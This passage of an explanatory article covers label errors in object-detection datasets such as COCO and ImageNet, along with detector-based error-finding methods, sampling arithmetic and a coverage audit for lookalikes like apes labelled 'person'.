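With new labels for both training and testing, AP for "person" fell 9 points on COCO and rose 28 on Open Images. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their own labeling rules, which made "person" harder to detect in COCO and easier in Open Images. For COCO, they told annotators to box body parts, reflections and people in posters. For Open Images, annotators skipped reflections, photographs and any body part smaller than a fifth of the body, and aimed for no more than 15 boxes per class in an image.

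The COCO columns also suggest that the new labels did not make the detector worse at finding people, and that the overall drop comes from the harder test. On the old test labels, the detector's AP for "person" was almost the same whether it had trained on the old or the new labels. On the new test labels, training on the new labels raised its AP from 37.6 to 42.4.

Two choices in the study show how a label audit can leave gaps in coverage. Ma and colleagues used only COCO images that already had a box from one of the five classes, so a photograph of a gorilla alone would not have been included unless someone had mislabelled it. They also removed any image that had no boxes left after relabelling, which was nearly 10% of the Open Images sample. The errors they found included a cat and a fox labelled "dog". Once the wrong box is deleted, such a photograph is a useful hard negative for "dog",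 which is lost if the image is removed from the training set.

### How software finds label errors

Relabelling everything costs too much for most projects, so researchers use detectors to find the labels most worth checking. In the simplest method, they run a detector on the labelled images and list every detection that matches no label. A reviewer then checks the list, usually starting with the highest confidence scores. If the detector reports a person with a score of 0.95 where there is no labelled box, the annotators may have missed someone.

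Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a network for the task instead. Since few datasets come with a list of their errors, they created the errors themselves:

1. They started with a labelled dataset and assumed that its labels were correct.
2. For each object, they introduced an error with a probability of 20%. They either deleted the label ("drop"), gave it a random other class ("flip") or added a label where there was no object ("spawn"), each equally often. They kept a record of every change.
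3. They repeated this to make several copies of the dataset with different errors, two for COCO and ten for Pascal VOC.
4. They ran an ordinary detector on the images to get a second opinion on each object.
5. They trained another network on the photograph, the altered labels, the detector's predictions and a map of the differences between the last two. Its task was to mark the altered labels.
6. To audit a real dataset, they gave the trained network the original labels in place of the altered ones.

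On COCO with artificial errors, the network found 76% of the errors, and 51% of its proposals were correct. Ranking unmatched detections by confidence found only 44% of the errors, but 63% of its proposals were correct.

Real errors were harder to find. In 200 COCO images, 35 of the network's 85 proposals were real errors. In 200 Pascal VOC images, 13 of its 70 proposals were. On Cityscapes, where the method checked outlines instead of boxes, it found 323 of 459 known errors but also made 4,568 other proposals, so a reviewer would have to check about 15 proposals for each error. The 459 errors came from reviewing the proposals of this method and one other, so the 70% detection rate does not account for errors that both methods missed.

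Each artificial error changes a label to a random class, so on COCO's list a dog becomes a cat in only one of 79 flips and is far more likely to become something like a toaster or a kite. The network is therefore trained on few of the plausible mistakes that people make, which matters for apes.

The 2026 re-annotation made it possible to test other methods on thousands of real errors, although the test did not include the 2025 method. ObjectLab ranks whole images by the quality of their labels, MetaDetect estimates whether each detection is correct, and loss inspection looks for an unusually high loss. These are the results for COCO's full list of errors, each at the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall:

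| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All unmatched detections | 2.1% | 98.3% |
| Unmatched detections ranked by confidence | 37.9% | 51.1% |
| MetaDetect | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| ObjectLab | 34.5% | 27.9% |
| Loss inspection | 13.9% | 31.1% |

The list has 24,209 errors. A reviewer checking every unmatched detection would look at about 1.1 million boxes in 5,000 images. With the confidence ranking, the reviewer would look at about 33,000 boxes and find about 12,000 errors. This simple ranking was also the best method on the other three datasets, but when the test included only large, clear errors, MetaDetect did slightly better on COCO and Pascal VOC and much better on KITTI. Loss inspection was at a disadvantage because its detector had less than half of Grounding DINO's AP on COCO.

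### Errors that the detector shares

All these methods depend on a disagreement between the labels and a detector, so the detector's mistakes limit what they can find. In one experiment on Cityscapes, Penquitt and colleagues (2025) removed the photograph from their network's input, and the network did slightly better on artificial errors. It could evidently do the task just by comparing the labels with the detector's predictions.

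Suppose a gorilla has no box and the detector reports a person there with a score of 0.9. The gorilla then ranks near the top of the list as a probable missing "person" label. A reviewer who rejects the proposal has found an object that fools the detector. A careless reviewer, or software that accepts high-scoring proposals automatically, adds a "person" box to the gorilla and makes the labels worse.

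If annotators consistently boxed gorillas as "person", a detector trained on their labels will probably do the same. No gorilla will then appear on the list of disagreements between the labels and the detector. Splitting the dataset and checking each part with a detector trained on the rest does not help, because every part contains the same mistake. The auditor needs a model that learned "gorilla" from other data, or a person who checks the boxes without seeing any predictions.

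### Wrong labels in wildlife images

Annotators can also agree on a wrong name because none of them knows the right one. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) asked 20 wildlife experts to check the validation images for the 269 wild animal classes in ImageNet-1K, which labels whole images and supplied the photographs for COCO-FP. Of the 13,450 images, 12.3% did not show the animal named in the label. The share ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, and in five classes more than 90% of the images were mislabeled.

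The worst class was the black-footed ferret, a rare wild species. Only one of its 50 images was right if the published error rate of 98% is exact, though the text gives the number as two, and almost all the others showed pet ferrets. The kit fox is also a species, but 92% of the images in its class were wrong, mostly because they showed the young of other foxes, which are called kits. The original annotators were members of the public checking pictures from a web search, so they tended to accept a familiar animal with a similar name.

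Two primate biology researchers and a zoo keeper who specialises in primates checked the images of monkeys and apes. Luccioni and Rolnick do not give a separate error rate for these classes. None of them is among the ten classes with the highest error rates, but the tenth has 60% wrong images, so a primate class could still have many errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) say they published the experts' summarised answers, which should be enough to calculate the rate. They also say they counted an image as correct if the experts were evenly split, so the overall error rate of 12.3% is, if anything, too low.

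The experts also recorded a human in 6.3% of the mammal images, so anyone using such photographs as negative examples has to check them for people first. Another 2% showed a toy, a painting or some other artificial animal.

A training set can also have gaps in coverage even when its labels are correct. Every image in the class "jay" shows a jay, so the class would pass a label audit. But 62% of the images show the blue jay, one of 49 species, and many of the other species look very different. The class "person" could similarly have too few images of people in unusual positions.

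In wildlife surveys, the effect of wrong labels depends on what researchers want to measure. In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs from Kenya and Nepal, some of which they deliberately mislabelled. Estimates of the number of species at each camera stayed close to the experts' figures with up to 10% of the labels wrong. Halving the training set also had little effect on these estimates, and the choice of network made no difference.

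Errors affect this measure less, because one correct detection is enough to record a species at a camera. Estimates for individual species were more sensitive to lower accuracy, especially for rare species and lookalikes. A project that counts species could therefore use labels that would be too inaccurate for counting chimpanzees. The study covers classifiers that identify animals in boxes already drawn around them, so it does not measure how wrong labels affect the detection of people.

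Bevan and colleagues also describe a practical way to check labels before training. They checked a random 10% of the images of each species and relabelled the whole species if more than 3% of the sample was wrong. Checking each species separately can reveal errors in a rare species that would barely change the overall error rate. The check is less reliable for species with few images. A species with 200 images has a sample of only 20, and if 5% of its labels are wrong, there is about a one in three chance that the sample contains no errors.

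### What a random sample can rule out

The same arithmetic applies to apes among "person" boxes. Suppose an auditor draws 300 "person" boxes at random from a dataset and finds no apes. If a share *p* of all the boxes contains an ape, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the share of boxes that contain apes, *p*, is 0.1%, a random sample of 300 boxes has a 74% chance of missing them all. That chance drops to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. An auditor who finds no apes in the sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that they make up no more than about 1% of the boxes. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.

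COCO has 257,253 labelled people, so the 1% limit allows for about 2,560 apes. To lower the limit to 0.01%, or 26 apes, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 boxes without finding an ape. In the 2026 re-annotation, annotators took 2.3 seconds on average to name an object in a COCO image. At that speed, the check would take about 19 hours.

Even 26 apes could matter if all of them have "person" boxes, because the fraction of apes labeled "person" (*k*/*n*) is then 1, however small their share of the whole "person" class.

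A targeted search is a better way to find apes labelled "person" than a random sample. The auditor can use an open-vocabulary detector to rank the "person" boxes by how well they match "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", and look at the best matches first. This may find in an hour what a random sample would miss. It makes sense to check a random sample as well, because only the sample puts an upper limit on the number of apes that the detector failed to recognise.

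Both checks cover only "person" boxes, so they miss apes that have no box. To estimate how many unboxed apes there are, the auditor has to sample whole images.

### Carrying out a coverage audit

A coverage audit starts from the objects that might fool the detector and works back to the training set. For the class "person", it could have these steps:

1. List the lookalikes and difficult cases, such as apes, monkeys, statues, mannequins, posters, lone hands, and people who are climbing, lying down or upside down. False detections from earlier use belong on the list too.
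2. Find out how the training set treats each one. It may be absent, unboxed, boxed as "person" or inside an ignored region. For COCO, the longer class list of LVIS helps with this step.
3. Decide in advance what the detector should do. A statue should probably get no box, but whether a lone hand counts as a person depends on the product.
4. Collect test images of each case, if possible from the cameras that will use the detector, and keep them out of training.
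5. Run the detector once with a very low threshold, save all the boxes, and count the "person" boxes on each kind of object at several higher thresholds.
6. Measure recall on images of real people at the same thresholds.

COCO-FP is a useful template for the fifth step, but it uses images that had already fooled a detector. To estimate how often an error occurs, the auditor has to choose images without looking at any detector's output. The images should also come from many places and days, because 300 frames of the same chimpanzee amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

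The results might look like this for 300 images of each kind, with one animal, object or person in each. The numbers are invented.

| Test images | "Person" boxes at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 90 | 45 | 9 |
| Statues | 210 | 180 | 120 |
| Dogs | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 285 | 270 | 210 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would remove 36 of the 45 errors on chimpanzees, but the detector would also miss 60 more people. The nine remaining errors would be 3% of the chimpanzee images, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 5.6%. Retraining with chimpanzees as negative examples is probably the better remedy. For dogs, a threshold of 0.5 is enough, although with zero errors in 300 images, the true error rate could still be up to 1%.

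The second step helps explain such results. If the training set has no chimpanzees, the developer can add some as negative examples. If it has chimpanzees boxed as "person", the developer has to correct those boxes first, or the old labels will counteract the new examples.

A coverage audit can test only the cases someone thought to list, but reviewing the detector's alerts during its first weeks of use can reveal others. Before retraining, the camera in the earlier reserve example sent 145 alerts a month. At two seconds each, a ranger could check a month's alerts in about five minutes.
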